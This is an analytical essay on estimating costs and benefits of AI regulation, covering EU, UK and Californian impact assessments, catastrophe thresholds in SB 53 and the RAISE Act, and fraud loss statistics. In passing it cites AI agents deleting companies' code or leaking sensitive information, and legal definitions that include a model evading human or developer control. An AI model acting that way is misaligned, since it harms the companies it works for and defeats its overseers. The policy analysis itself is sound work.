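In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen its digital rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The part on AI took effect in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, it moves the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) accompanied the proposals but was not a full impact assessment.

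The best-known figure from the package is the €5 billion that officials forecast businesses would save in administrative costs by 2029, given in the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to national governments. The Commission's *Digital package* page describes this as one-off savings of up to €5 billion from changes to data, AI and cybersecurity rules together, so citing the whole amount as the saving from delaying the AI Act would be a mistake.

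The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* criticizes the savings estimates as simplistic and one-sided, and warns that other effects could outweigh the savings. This criticism is fair, at least for the postponement. Delaying a safety rule saves compliance costs but also delays the reduction in harm, so an assessment should subtract the harm the rule would have prevented in the meantime from the savings. The Commission had no figure to subtract in 2025 because it had not put a value on that harm in 2021.

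The original assessment's cost estimate was also incomplete. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that compliance was proving more burdensome than the EU had expected, because member states were slow to name the responsible authorities and the technical standards were not ready. A per-application estimate can easily leave out such costs, since it is based on the assumption that a company can find out what the law requires and has someone to check its work.

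### Why the British total was negative

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) compared three policies with doing nothing. The department published it with a white paper, as a draft for consultation. It covered ten years at a discount rate of 3.5 percent:

| Policy | Costs | Monetized benefits | Net present value | Reduction in AI harm |
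|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1: existing regulators follow voluntary principles | £203.4 million | £35.9 million | −£167.6 million | Low |
| Option 2 (preferred): regulators must consider the principles, with central support | £387.0 million | £35.9 million | −£351.1 million | Medium |
| Option 3: a new AI regulator with requirements like the EU's | £7,566.7 million | £56.7 million | −£7,510.1 million | High |

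The −£167.6 million is sometimes taken for the result of the government's preferred policy, but it belongs to option 1.

All three totals are negative because the department monetized only one benefit, the extra profit AI companies would make if regulation led the public to trust AI more. It rated the reduction in harm as low, medium or high, so the totals exclude it. The policies that prevent more harm therefore have worse totals, from doing nothing, which prevents none, to Option 3, which prevents the most.

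The department chose option 2 anyway, after assessing the options against its objectives for growth, public trust and international leadership. Option 2 was £183.5 million worse than option 1 on the monetized total, so the choice implies that ministers thought its additional unpriced benefits were worth at least that much over ten years. It also implies that they thought the further benefits of option 3 were worth less than another £7.2 billion. The department never put these judgments in monetary terms, so a critic could not easily challenge them.

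The monetized benefit also rests on weak evidence. For 2023, the department calculated most of it as follows:

**0.05 × 40% × 0.12 × £11,232 million × 10% = £2.7 million**

The first number, which the department obtained from experts, is the increase in trust under options 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. The 40 percent is the share of consumers' perceived risks that AI regulation would affect. The 0.12 is the effect of lower perceived risk on intention to buy, taken from research on online shopping. The last two numbers are the UK AI industry's revenue and profit margin. A similar calculation for data sharing added £0.1 million.

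The department gave the trust and shopping figures a red rating, its lowest for confidence. It gave the same rating to several assumptions behind the costs, including the shares of businesses that would take action (80 percent of AI companies and 10 percent of companies that use AI, under option 2). It also assumed that companies under the two milder options would face 10 percent of the EU's compliance costs, and noted that it had no evidence for this. It took the EU costs from the CEPS study, so part of the dispute over the AI Act also applies to the British total.

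### The model behind the British figures

The department relied on a market model built by the consultancy Frontier Economics. The firm's *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023) compared a central AI regulator and a set of changes to existing sector rules with a baseline of no new AI regulation. Frontier Economics estimated how bans, compliance costs, consumer trust and investor uncertainty would change the size of the AI market over a decade. It also included the costs for regulators and for companies that develop AI for their own use.

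The Frontier Economics model counts the sales lost to a ban but not the harm the ban prevents. Frontier considered bans the main tool for preventing harm, and they reduced the value of the market more than any other measure. If a banned system would have brought in £1 million a year in sales and caused the public £5 million in harm, the model would record only the lost £1 million. Frontier warned readers to consider the numbers together with the written discussion of harm, but could not say which form of regulation would prevent more harm.

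They did offer one illustration of what a harm estimate might look like. An earlier study had put the cost of workplace discrimination in the UK at £127 billion. If AI caused 1 percent of it, and regulation reduced the probability of a discriminatory outcome by 10 percent, the benefit would be:

**£127 billion × 1% × 10% = £127 million**

Frontier Economics rounded this to about £100 million. The department repeated the example but did not add it to the totals, and could not establish what period the £127 billion covered. If the £100 million benefit recurred every year, its present value over ten years would be about £830 million, and option 2's net present value would rise from −£351 million to about £480 million.

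The 1 percent and the 10 percent were hypothetical, so the department was right to leave the result out of its main estimate. But the example has the right structure, with the 1 percent standing for the *AI-attributable loss*, the part of a loss that would not have occurred without AI, and the 10 percent for the effect size. The department could have shown the result as a separate scenario, which would have let readers see that the sign of the total depended on two numbers nobody had measured.

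Unusually for an assessment of this kind, the department also listed existential risk from artificial general intelligence (AI able to work in any field that requires human-level intelligence) among the costs that AI development could impose on outsiders. It said that someone could program such a system to do something devastating, or that the system could pursue a beneficial goal by destructive means. The department concluded that it would be prudent to build the capacity to regulate these risks, but it did not estimate their probability, put a money value on them or estimate how far any of the three policies would reduce them.

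### California's estimate of avoided cybercrime

An assessment for California's privacy agency, by contrast, estimated a very large benefit. The agency's rules require certain businesses to audit their cybersecurity, assess the risks of handling personal information, and let people opt out of some automated decisions. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated that the rules would cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year and an average of $1.0 billion a year over ten years. Audits accounted for about $2.0 billion of the first-year cost, and the requirements on automated decisions for $835 million. Using a model of the state economy, they also forecast a loss of 98,000 jobs in the first year, followed by a recovery as the benefits grew.

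They put the benefits at $1.5 billion in 2027, rising to $66.3 billion in 2036. The California Department of Finance (2024) gives the average as $18.6 billion a year. All of it comes from seven kinds of cybercrime, including ransomware, identity theft and fraud through hacked business email accounts. The calculation for each year is short:

**benefit = losses reported to the FBI ÷ 20% × 12.6%**

Behnke and colleagues forecast $2.4 billion in reported losses for 2027. They assumed that victims report only 20 percent of losses, which puts total losses at $12 billion, and that the rules would prevent 12.6 percent of that total, or $1.5 billion. The forecast, the reporting rate and the prevention rate each have a serious weakness.

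The growth in losses affects the result most. The economists calculated the yearly growth rate by dividing the total growth from 2016 to 2023 by the number of years. By this method, a loss that rises eightfold in seven years, or by 700 percent, grows 100 percent a year. But a loss that doubles every year for seven years becomes 128 times as large, so a rate calculated this way is far too high to compound. The economists must have compounded it, because their forecast of reported losses rises from $2.4 billion in 2027 to $105.2 billion in 2036, an average of 52 percent a year. After the adjustment for unreported crime, the seven crimes would cost California $526 billion in 2036, well over a tenth of the state's current economic output.

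The 20 percent reporting rate comes from the victims of a single ransomware group, Hive. Behnke and colleagues applied it to all seven crimes because they had no other figure. They also assumed that unreported losses were as large, on average, as reported ones, though people may be less likely to report a small loss.

The effect size of 12.6 percent comes from an IBM survey of data breaches around the world, in which a breach cost organizations with a high level of noncompliance $560,000 more than the average. This difference between companies does not show that an audit requirement would lower the cost of a breach by the same percentage, since companies that ignore regulations may have weak security for other reasons. The figure also does not measure how many breaches a rule would prevent, and it does not cover crimes such as tricking a phone company into transferring a victim's number.

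The result was unstable. In July 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) expected a first-year benefit of about $2 billion from an assumed 10 percent reduction in a subset of cybercrimes. That implies about $20 billion in underlying losses, compared with $12 billion in the assessment dated a month later.

The rules would still pass the cost-benefit test if losses stayed at their 2027 level, since the benefit would be $1.5 billion a year and the average cost $1.0 billion. If the rules also prevented only half as much crime as Behnke and colleagues assumed, the benefit would fall to about $750 million, less than the cost.

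### What the cybercrime figure hides about automated decisions

The Californian package's rules on automated decisions, the part closest to AI regulation, have no monetized benefit. Behnke and colleagues expected these rules to reduce discrimination and give people more control over their information, but they had no data to estimate a dollar value for either. The California Privacy Protection Agency also noted that cognitive biases can make consumers poor judges of privacy risk, which is a problem for any attempt to value privacy by asking people what they would pay for it.

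On the monetized figures alone, the automated-decision rules fail a cost-benefit test, because they cost $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year, with no monetized benefit. They look worthwhile only because the agency assessed them in the same package as the cybersecurity audits. An agency can avoid this by reporting costs and benefits for each part of a package that it could adopt separately.

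Business groups concentrated on the costs. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) commissioned a review from Capitol Matrix Consulting (2024), whose analysts pointed out that the agency had counted only wages and payments to contractors and left out the effects of changes in behavior, such as consumers opting out. CalChamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) adds that the agency underestimated pay rates for auditors and employees. By February 2025 CalChamber (2025) had cited the review as evidence that the rules would leave the state with a net loss. The chamber represents the companies that would have to comply, but the objection about behavior is sound. It applies to benefits too, because an opt-out that costs a company revenue may be worth something to the person who uses it.

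The agency narrowed the rules during 2025, especially those on automated decisions. It estimated that the first-year cost of the automated-decision rules fell to about $143 million, mostly because far fewer businesses had to comply. People who lost the protections also lost their benefits, but those benefits had never been given a dollar value, so the change appeared in the figures only as a saving. According to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making, Risk Assessments*, the agency announced final approval in September 2025. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, with some requirements phasing in over several years.

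### The precedents compared

None of these governments estimated the probability or monetary cost of a catastrophe. An agency doing so for the testing rule could multiply a baseline loss by an effect size, as the Californian calculation does, but it would need to get its catastrophe figures from other sources.

| Rule | Costs monetized | Harms monetized | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2021 proposal | €9,000–14,500 one-off per application, plus €5,000–8,000 recurring | None | Not treated |
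| EU Digital Omnibus, 2025 proposal | Savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, across data, AI and cybersecurity rules | None in the savings figure | Not part of the savings figure |
| UK AI regulation, 2023, preferred option | £387.0 million over ten years | None; the £35.9 million benefit is extra profit for AI companies | Described in words, with no probability or value |
| California privacy rules, 2024 assessment | $3.5 billion in the first year; $1.0 billion a year on average over ten years | Seven kinds of cybercrime: $1.5 billion in 2027, rising to $66.3 billion in 2036 | Not treated |

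## Defining the harm, the baseline and the effect of the rule

An agency needs a fuller description of the hypothetical rule costing $500 million a year before it can estimate the rule's benefits. The rule applies to *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable AI models. They must test each new model before release. They must also protect its *weights*, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The $500 million includes only spending beyond the testing and security that developers would pay for without the rule.

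### Turning "catastrophe" into a countable event

An agency can assign a probability to an event only if people could later agree on whether it had happened. The definition therefore needs to specify the event's minimum size, its place and period, and AI's part in it.

California's SB 53 specifies both the size of the harm and AI's part in it. The law, recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The threshold of 50 people was a political choice, and an earlier version of the bill, described in a California State Assembly committee analysis, set it at 100.

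The New York State Legislature used California's definition when it rewrote the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under both laws, a fall in share prices does not count as lost property. An impact assessment should normally leave out such falls too, because share prices fall in anticipation of losses that the analyst may already have counted.

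In October 2026, Politico reported that the AI company Anthropic had shown members of Congress a draft federal bill with the same numbers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was both foreseeable and imminent. Other bills have no minimum size. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which two senators introduced in 2025, would have the Energy Department estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These range from loss of control to serious erosion of civil liberties, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

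Researchers often use "catastrophe" to mean a far larger harm. A 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as an event that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) uses philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers human extinction and the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.

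| Definition | Minimum size | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading human control |
| Anthropic's draft bill, as reported | The same | A biological weapon; a cyberattack; evading the developer's control |
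| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (proposed) | None | Several types of incident, including loss of control |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | A tenth of humanity killed within five years | Any |
| Existential risk | Extinction, or permanent and drastic loss of potential | Any |

A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, roughly 16 million times the smallest death toll that meets California's definition. A probability estimated under one definition is therefore almost no help in estimating the probability under the other.

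The statutory threshold is also only a minimum. At $10 million per death, an incident that kills 51 people causes a loss of $510 million, about one year's cost of the rule, but an incident that kills 5 million people meets the same definition. An agency can deal with this by dividing the harm into bands. With invented numbers:

| Deaths in the incident | Average deaths | Probability per year | Expected loss per year |
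|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 1,000 | 200 | 2% | $40 million |
| 1,001 to 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% | $200 million |
| More than 100,000 | 10 million | 0.001% | $1 billion |

About four-fifths of the expected loss comes from the least likely band, so an analyst who multiplied the total probability by the size of a typical incident would miss most of it.

None of the three statutory texts limits where the victims are or when the harm occurs, so the agency has to add both limits. Under the 2003 Circular A-4, the main analysis would count deaths in the United States. The agency also has to narrow the phrase "materially contribute". If a group planning an attack had a 40 percent chance of success without a model and a 50 percent chance with it, the model would contribute materially, but only a fifth of the expected loss would be attributable to AI.

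The single-incident condition excludes harm spread across many small incidents. If criminals used AI to take $20,000 from each of 100,000 people, the losses would total $2 billion but would probably not count as one incident. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the draft bill's threshold is too high and leaves out AI-powered fraud. This is a fair objection to the bill as a general AI law, but in an impact assessment it is better to treat fraud as a separate harm, because analysts have cases of fraud to count but no catastrophes. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, found no damages above $1 billion or widespread deaths in the incident reports that leading AI companies had disclosed by November 2026.

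For the rest of this section, the harm is one incident in the United States, in a given calendar year, in which a highly capable AI model materially contributes to 100,000 deaths. At $10 million per death, the loss is $1 trillion. At the annual probability of 0.1 percent used earlier, the baseline expected loss is $1 billion a year, or 100 deaths. For simplicity, we assume all of that loss is attributable to AI.

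### What would happen without the rule

The baseline has to include precautions that developers already take. California's legislators found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, though not all of them reported consistently. An agency should count only the precautions it expects to last, since a company can drop a voluntary one that becomes expensive.

State law makes some of these promises enforceable. The main duties in both state laws apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, assess catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. In New York, a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations. But neither law lets officials block a release because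 a model did badly in testing. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and secure them against theft, so a developer that sells in Europe will already do some of what the hypothetical rule requires.

The federal government already has some power to intervene. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic halted access to two of its models on June 12, 2026, because of export-control restrictions, and restored it on July 1. An agency that left this existing power out of its baseline would overstate the rule's effect.

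Pending bills belong in an alternative scenario, not the main baseline. Anthropic's draft would override some state AI laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If a federal measure replaces state protections, its assessment has to subtract the benefits those protections were providing.

Some of the danger comes from models the rule would not cover, including models built abroad and *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download. If analysts define the harm by what happens to people in the United States, they have to include these models in the baseline probability, even though the rule cannot make them safer. California's legislators acknowledged the problem when they found that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in the future.

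### Why a baseline for one year goes out of date

Dangerous abilities get cheaper to acquire after someone has demonstrated them. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models how this affects attempts to keep such abilities from untrustworthy people and groups. In the model, actors seek an ability when it is worth more to them than it costs to acquire. The cost falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads, so more actors find the ability worth having. Enforcers then have more actors to watch, and can eventually have more than they can keep up with, so controls can weaken even if government policy never changes.

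Suppose an ability costs $1 billion to reproduce in 2027 and the cost halves every year. It then costs $125 million in 2030 and about $2 million in 2036, when a small company or a criminal group could afford it. Suppose also that the expected loss in 2027 is $1 billion, and covered developers account for 80 percent of it, or $800 million. By 2036 the expected loss has tripled to $3 billion because many more actors have the ability, but covered developers account for 20 percent of it, or $600 million.

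An agency that used the 2027 baseline for every year would estimate the harm covered by the rule at $800 million a year. If it updated total harm for 2036 but not the share covered by the rule, its estimate for that year would be $2.4 billion, four times the correct figure. The baseline therefore needs yearly forecasts of both total harm and the covered share.

Legal thresholds based on computing power also go out of date. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, notes that better algorithms can weaken such thresholds and force governments to monitor smaller computing clusters. If developers needed half as much computing power each year for the same result, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2027 would take about 10^25 in 2030, well below the threshold in both state laws. California has partly prepared for this by having its Department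 of Technology recommend updated definitions every year.

Sytsma concludes that measures that raise the cost of acquisition, such as export controls, delay it for a limited time. The rule's security measures would work in the same way, because stealing a model is a cheap way to acquire it, so an agency should value them as a delay. If an ability adds $1 billion a year to the expected loss and better security keeps it from spreading for two years, the total benefit is $2 billion before discounting, not $1 billion a year indefinitely. The benefit lasts longer if governments use the two years to build defenses. Sytsma recommends concentrating on the inputs that turn an ability into a harm, which may stay scarce after the models are widely available. For a biological weapon, these could include laboratory materials.

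The framework is deliberately simplified, so an agency would still have to estimate how fast costs are falling for the ability it is worried about. The covered share may also fall more slowly than in the example, because frontier developers keep producing new abilities before anyone else.

### How the effect shrinks

Evidence on how much a rule reduces harm is scarce, but an agency can at least break the effect into parts that people can check separately. Suppose pre-release tests find a dangerous ability 80 percent of the time, developers act on 90 percent of the findings, and their safeguards stop 70 percent of the harm. Multiplying these gives a reduction of about 50 percent compared with a developer that takes no precautions.

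It would be a mistake to enter 50 percent in the core formula. Some of that reduction is already in the baseline, and the rule will not reach every source of the risk:

| Adjustment | Invented assumption | Baseline risk removed | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The rule halves the risk | 50% | $500 million |
| Overlap with other rules and voluntary safeguards | These already cut the risk from 100 to 80; the rule cuts it to 50 | 37.5% | $375 million |
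| Coverage | Covered developers account for 80% of the baseline risk | 30% | $300 million |
| Partial compliance | Developers with 80% of the covered risk comply | 24% | $240 million |
| Displacement | A quarter of the prevented risk returns through uncovered models | 18% | $180 million |

The unadjusted benefit equals the rule's cost, and the adjusted benefit is just over a third of that cost. Using the covered share forecast for 2036 lowers the effect size to 4.5 percent, but the baseline risk is also larger, so the benefit is still $135 million.

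An agency should weight compliance by each developer's share of the risk, not by the number of companies. If eight of ten developers comply but the other two account for 40 percent of the risk, the agency should use a compliance rate of 60 percent. Partial compliance also costs less than full compliance, so the agency has to reduce its cost estimate.

*Displacement* occurs when a rule moves a dangerous activity somewhere else. Someone blocked by one company's safeguards may turn to an open-weight model, or a developer may train its next model abroad. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns in CNAS (2026) that a more decentralized market can make it harder to control access to powerful AI. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June could provide some evidence on displacement, since an analyst with usage data could see how many customers switched and to which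 models. But people who want help with an attack may behave differently from ordinary customers.

### Losses the rule could cause

Besides requiring compliance spending, a rule can impose costs by delaying products that people would benefit from while they are tested before release. Suppose a new model is worth $12 billion a year more to its users than the one it replaces. A one-month delay would cost them about $1 billion, twice the yearly compliance cost, and a one-week delay would cost about $230 million. There may be no delay if developers can run the tests alongside work they would do anyway. Since a delay could cost more than compliance, the agency can ask developers for their release schedules to help estimate its length.

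*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares economic growth in two worlds, one where AI is restricted to tools that assist people and one with autonomous agents that can match human workers. The difference in growth is a poor measure of the testing rule's cost, because the rule would delay some agents without banning them.

A rule can also weaken competition. If each developer paid $50 million a year to comply, the cost would be 10 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.1 percent for one earning $50 billion. A revenue threshold protects smaller companies but gives them a reason to stay below it. Open-weight developers can't both publish a model's weights and protect them from copying. If the rule in effect banned such releases, the agency would have to count what users lost. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Center for Strategic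 and International Studies, cites preliminary evidence that open models could give the US military more suppliers and better cybersecurity.

The rule could also create new dangers. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let the Energy Department demand developers' code and model weights, and any central store of them would attract thieves. Delaying a model that helps defenders find software flaws would leave those flaws unfixed for longer.

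Opponents of mandatory testing argue that these losses outweigh the gains. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the testing bill would divert time and money from keeping America's lead in AI. *Important question*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors less regulation, makes the more measurable claim that regulatory costs themselves kill people, because people with lower incomes spend less on their health and safety. The institute estimates that one extra death results from each loss of about $75 million. At that rate, the rule's $500 million cost would cause about seven deaths a year.

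In the worked example, the rule avoids 18 expected deaths a year and causes seven through lost income, so it would still save lives on balance. But it fails the cost-benefit test because it costs about $28 million per death avoided, and the VSL is $10 million. Adding the seven deaths to the full $500 million would count the same loss of income twice.

The institute also counts the growth that displaced investment would have produced. For a rule that costs $1 billion and saves 50 lives, it calculates that this lost growth cancels out the lives saved after about ten years. However, if the $750 million of displaced investment grows at the stated 7 percent and the cost per induced death rises at 2 percent, this takes about 32 years.

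Supporters reply that safety can help AI spread. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models companies that hold back from using more capable AI because the security burden grows faster than the productivity gain, and finds that better governance can reverse this. The model concerns how companies govern their own systems, so it supports a government rule only if the rule improves that governance. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats risk management as a core part of a competitive national AI strategy. Druzin and colleagues rely instead on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against irreversible harm. The principle supports acting before the evidence is complete, but it does not show that this particular rule is the right action.

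The size of the harm could settle the dispute either way. If the event killed 100,000 people, the yearly benefit would be $180 million, well below the $500 million compliance cost. If it killed 1 million, with the same probability and effect size, the benefit would rise to $1.8 billion, enough to cover both the compliance cost and the cost of a one-month delay to one new model each year.

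## Measuring present losses from AI-enabled fraud, cyberattacks and incidents

An agency can estimate the cost of fraud and cyberattacks from records, but record-keepers rarely know whether a criminal used AI and almost never know whether the crime would have failed without it. The FBI linked $893 million of losses to AI in 2025. After allowing for unreported crime and for scams that would have worked without AI, the loss attributable to AI could plausibly range from less than half that figure to forty times it.

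### The FBI's complaints and its AI tag

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects online complaints from victims, and its analysts assign each one a crime type and a loss. According to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025. Losses from them totaled $20.9 billion, 26 percent more than in 2024. Investment scams accounted for $8.6 billion. Business email compromise, in which criminals use hacked or imitated accounts to redirect a company's payments, accounted for $3.0 billion.

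The report also has a new total for AI-related complaints. The 22,364 complaints were 2 percent of all complaints and accounted for $893 million, or 4 percent of the losses. The tag means only that a complaint mentions AI, so the total can miss fraud that used AI and include fraud that didn't. A victim who never realizes that a voice on the phone was synthetic won't mention AI, while someone who invested in a fake AI company probably will, even if the scammer didn't use AI. Overcounting could be large, because investment scams make up $632 million of the $893 million. The FBI emphasizes undercounting and believes that many victims of investment scams do not realize how far AI may be involved.

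The center's figures are much less useful for cyberattacks. The FBI recorded only $32 million in losses in 2025 from ransomware, software that locks a computer system until the victim pays. That figure leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims report no loss. Sixteen ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and their reported losses totaled zero. By comparison, the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses major attacks, estimated that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost £1.9 billion, mostly from halted production.

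Analysts should take these numbers from the FBI's own report. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that losses among people over 60 rose by 37 percent, but that was the increase in their complaints, and their losses rose by 59 percent.

### The FTC's reports and the losses nobody reports

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) runs Consumer Sentinel, a database of reports from the public and from nearly 180 other sources, including government agencies and companies. *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), an FTC statement to Congress, gives totals of 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses for 2025. The FTC sorts reports by the type of fraud, how the scammer made contact and how the victim paid, none of which shows whether the scammer used AI. IC3 is one of Sentinel's sources, so adding the two agencies' totals to get $36.8 billion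 counts some losses twice.

Both agencies miss most fraud. In a report on older consumers, the FTC (2025) estimated how much, using a study that compared the customer records from nine of its own court cases with the complaints it had received about the same companies. Where the average loss was under $1,000, 2.0 percent of victims had complained. Where it was higher, 6.7 percent had. The FTC divided reported losses by these rates to get its high estimate for 2024. For its low estimate, it assumed that everyone who lost $10,000 or more had complained:

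| Loss per victim | Reported losses | High estimate | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $154 million | $7.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $791 million | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | $176 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Total | $12.8 billion | $196 billion | $31 billion |

True losses were therefore between 2.5 and 15 times the reported amount. The whole difference between those two multiples comes from the largest losses. Nobody has measured how often people report losses that large, since none of the nine cases had an average loss as high as $10,000. California's privacy assessment has a 20 percent reporting rate, which is equivalent to multiplying reported losses by five. That multiple is within the range but has no better support.

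Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) multiplies the FBI's total for reported losses by about seven. It says AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", which is also about seven times the FBI's AI figure. But the FBI applies its AI label to complaints already counted in the main total, so the $6.3 billion is already part of the $148 billion. The $6.3 billion estimate also depends on the untested assumption that victims of AI-enabled fraud file complaints as often as other victims.

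### British banks, cyberattack estimates and insurance claims

Britain's fraud figures come from banks through their trade body, UK Finance, which reported losses of £1.17 billion from confirmed cases in 2024. About £722 million was taken without authorization, for example with stolen card details, and victims were tricked into sending the other £451 million. Banks learn of more cases than the police do because customers want refunds, but they miss losses that customers don't report. Like the FTC, UK Finance doesn't publish a total for AI-enabled fraud. Since October 2024, most British victims of bank-transfer scams have had a right to a refund of up to £85,000. A refund moves the loss from the customer to the banks, so an analyst should count the loss only once.

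Research that the British government published in November 2025 estimated that cyberattacks cost businesses £14.7 billion a year, about 0.5 percent of national output, and that a "significant" attack costs more than £190,000 on average. In the government's 2025 survey of businesses, the average cost of a company's most disruptive breach was £1,600. Much of this hundredfold difference arises because the survey also counts fraudulent emails that did little or no damage. An analyst who multiplied the number of attacks in the survey by the cost of a significant attack would greatly overstate total losses.

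Insurance claims are the most thoroughly checked loss figures, because insurers investigate before they pay. The Association of British Insurers reported £197 million in cyber claims for 2024, more than three times the previous year's total. That is just over 1 percent of the government's £14.7 billion estimate. Many firms have no cyber insurance, and policies exclude some losses and cap others. Insurers normally record how an attacker got in and what the damage cost, but they often cannot tell whether the attacker used AI.

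### What incident trackers count

Three well-known trackers cover a wider range of AI harms. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, relies on people to submit news stories and other reports, which its editors group into incidents. The OECD's monitor finds incidents by scanning news articles automatically. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AI Incident Database's entries by type and severity, so its count is not independent of that database.

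Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56 percent more than in 2023. AI may have caused more harm that year, but journalists were also writing much more about AI. Later counts could understate the growth in harm, because journalists stop reporting a kind of harm once it becomes common. Each entry counts as one incident, whether it concerns a false accusation against one person or an app that has produced fake nude images of thousands.

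The trackers rarely include losses in money. Jackson, drawing partly on the OECD's monitor, lists cases of AI agents deleting companies' code or leaking sensitive information, and of chatbots giving harmful advice. He cites earlier scenarios in which damaging AI incidents cost from millions to billions of dollars, but those costs come from comparisons with past cyberattacks, accidents and natural disasters. An agency can use the trackers to check whether it has overlooked a type of harm, but not to estimate total losses.

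| Source | Who reports | Figure | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Victims | $20.9 billion in 2025; $893 million with a mention of AI | Unreported crime; most business disruption |
| FTC | Consumers, agencies and companies | $15.9 billion in 2025 | Unreported fraud; AI use |
| UK Finance | Banks and payment firms | £1.17 billion in 2024 | Losses that banks never hear of; AI use |
| British government | Businesses and researchers | £14.7 billion a year from cyberattacks | Harm to individuals; AI use |
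| Association of British Insurers | Insurers | £197 million in cyber claims in 2024 | Uninsured losses; AI use |
| AI Incident Database | Volunteers, mostly from news stories | 233 incidents in 2024 | Unpublicized incidents; money values |

### How one answer can add billions to a survey

Researchers can find unreported crime by surveying the public, but a few answers can dominate the result. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explained the problem in *Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011). If researchers survey 1,000 people to estimate losses among 200 million adults, each respondent represents 200,000 people, so one who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate.

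Errors in reported losses tend to push the total up rather than cancel out, because people can exaggerate a loss by any amount but cannot report one below zero. Even a perfectly random sample can give a misleading total, because a small number of victims suffer most of the losses, and a sample of 1,000 may include none of them or one too many. In a 2006 FTC survey on identity theft, two people gave answers that would have added $37 billion to the estimate, more than everyone else's answers combined.

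Losses in complaint data are just as concentrated. Of the people who reported a loss to the FTC in 2024, 13 percent lost $10,000 or more, and they accounted for 93 percent of the money lost. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking for proof of the largest losses and by publishing the estimate with and without them.

### Where Deloitte's $40 billion comes from

The most widely repeated forecast of AI fraud comes from the consulting firm Deloitte. In May 2024, its Center for Financial Services projected that generative AI could help push US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. Deloitte gave a growth rate of 32 percent a year, but at that rate losses would reach only about $37 billion by 2027. Reaching $40 billion would take slightly more than 34 percent a year.

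The $12.3 billion came from FBI data and is close to the FBI's total of $12.5 billion for all internet crime in 2023, whether or not it involved AI. The $40 billion is therefore a projection of total fraud, and people who cite it as the cost of AI fraud are misreading it. They also can't attribute the whole increase to AI. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, or 57 percent a year, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that period. Deloitte projects slower growth than that, which could happen without AI.

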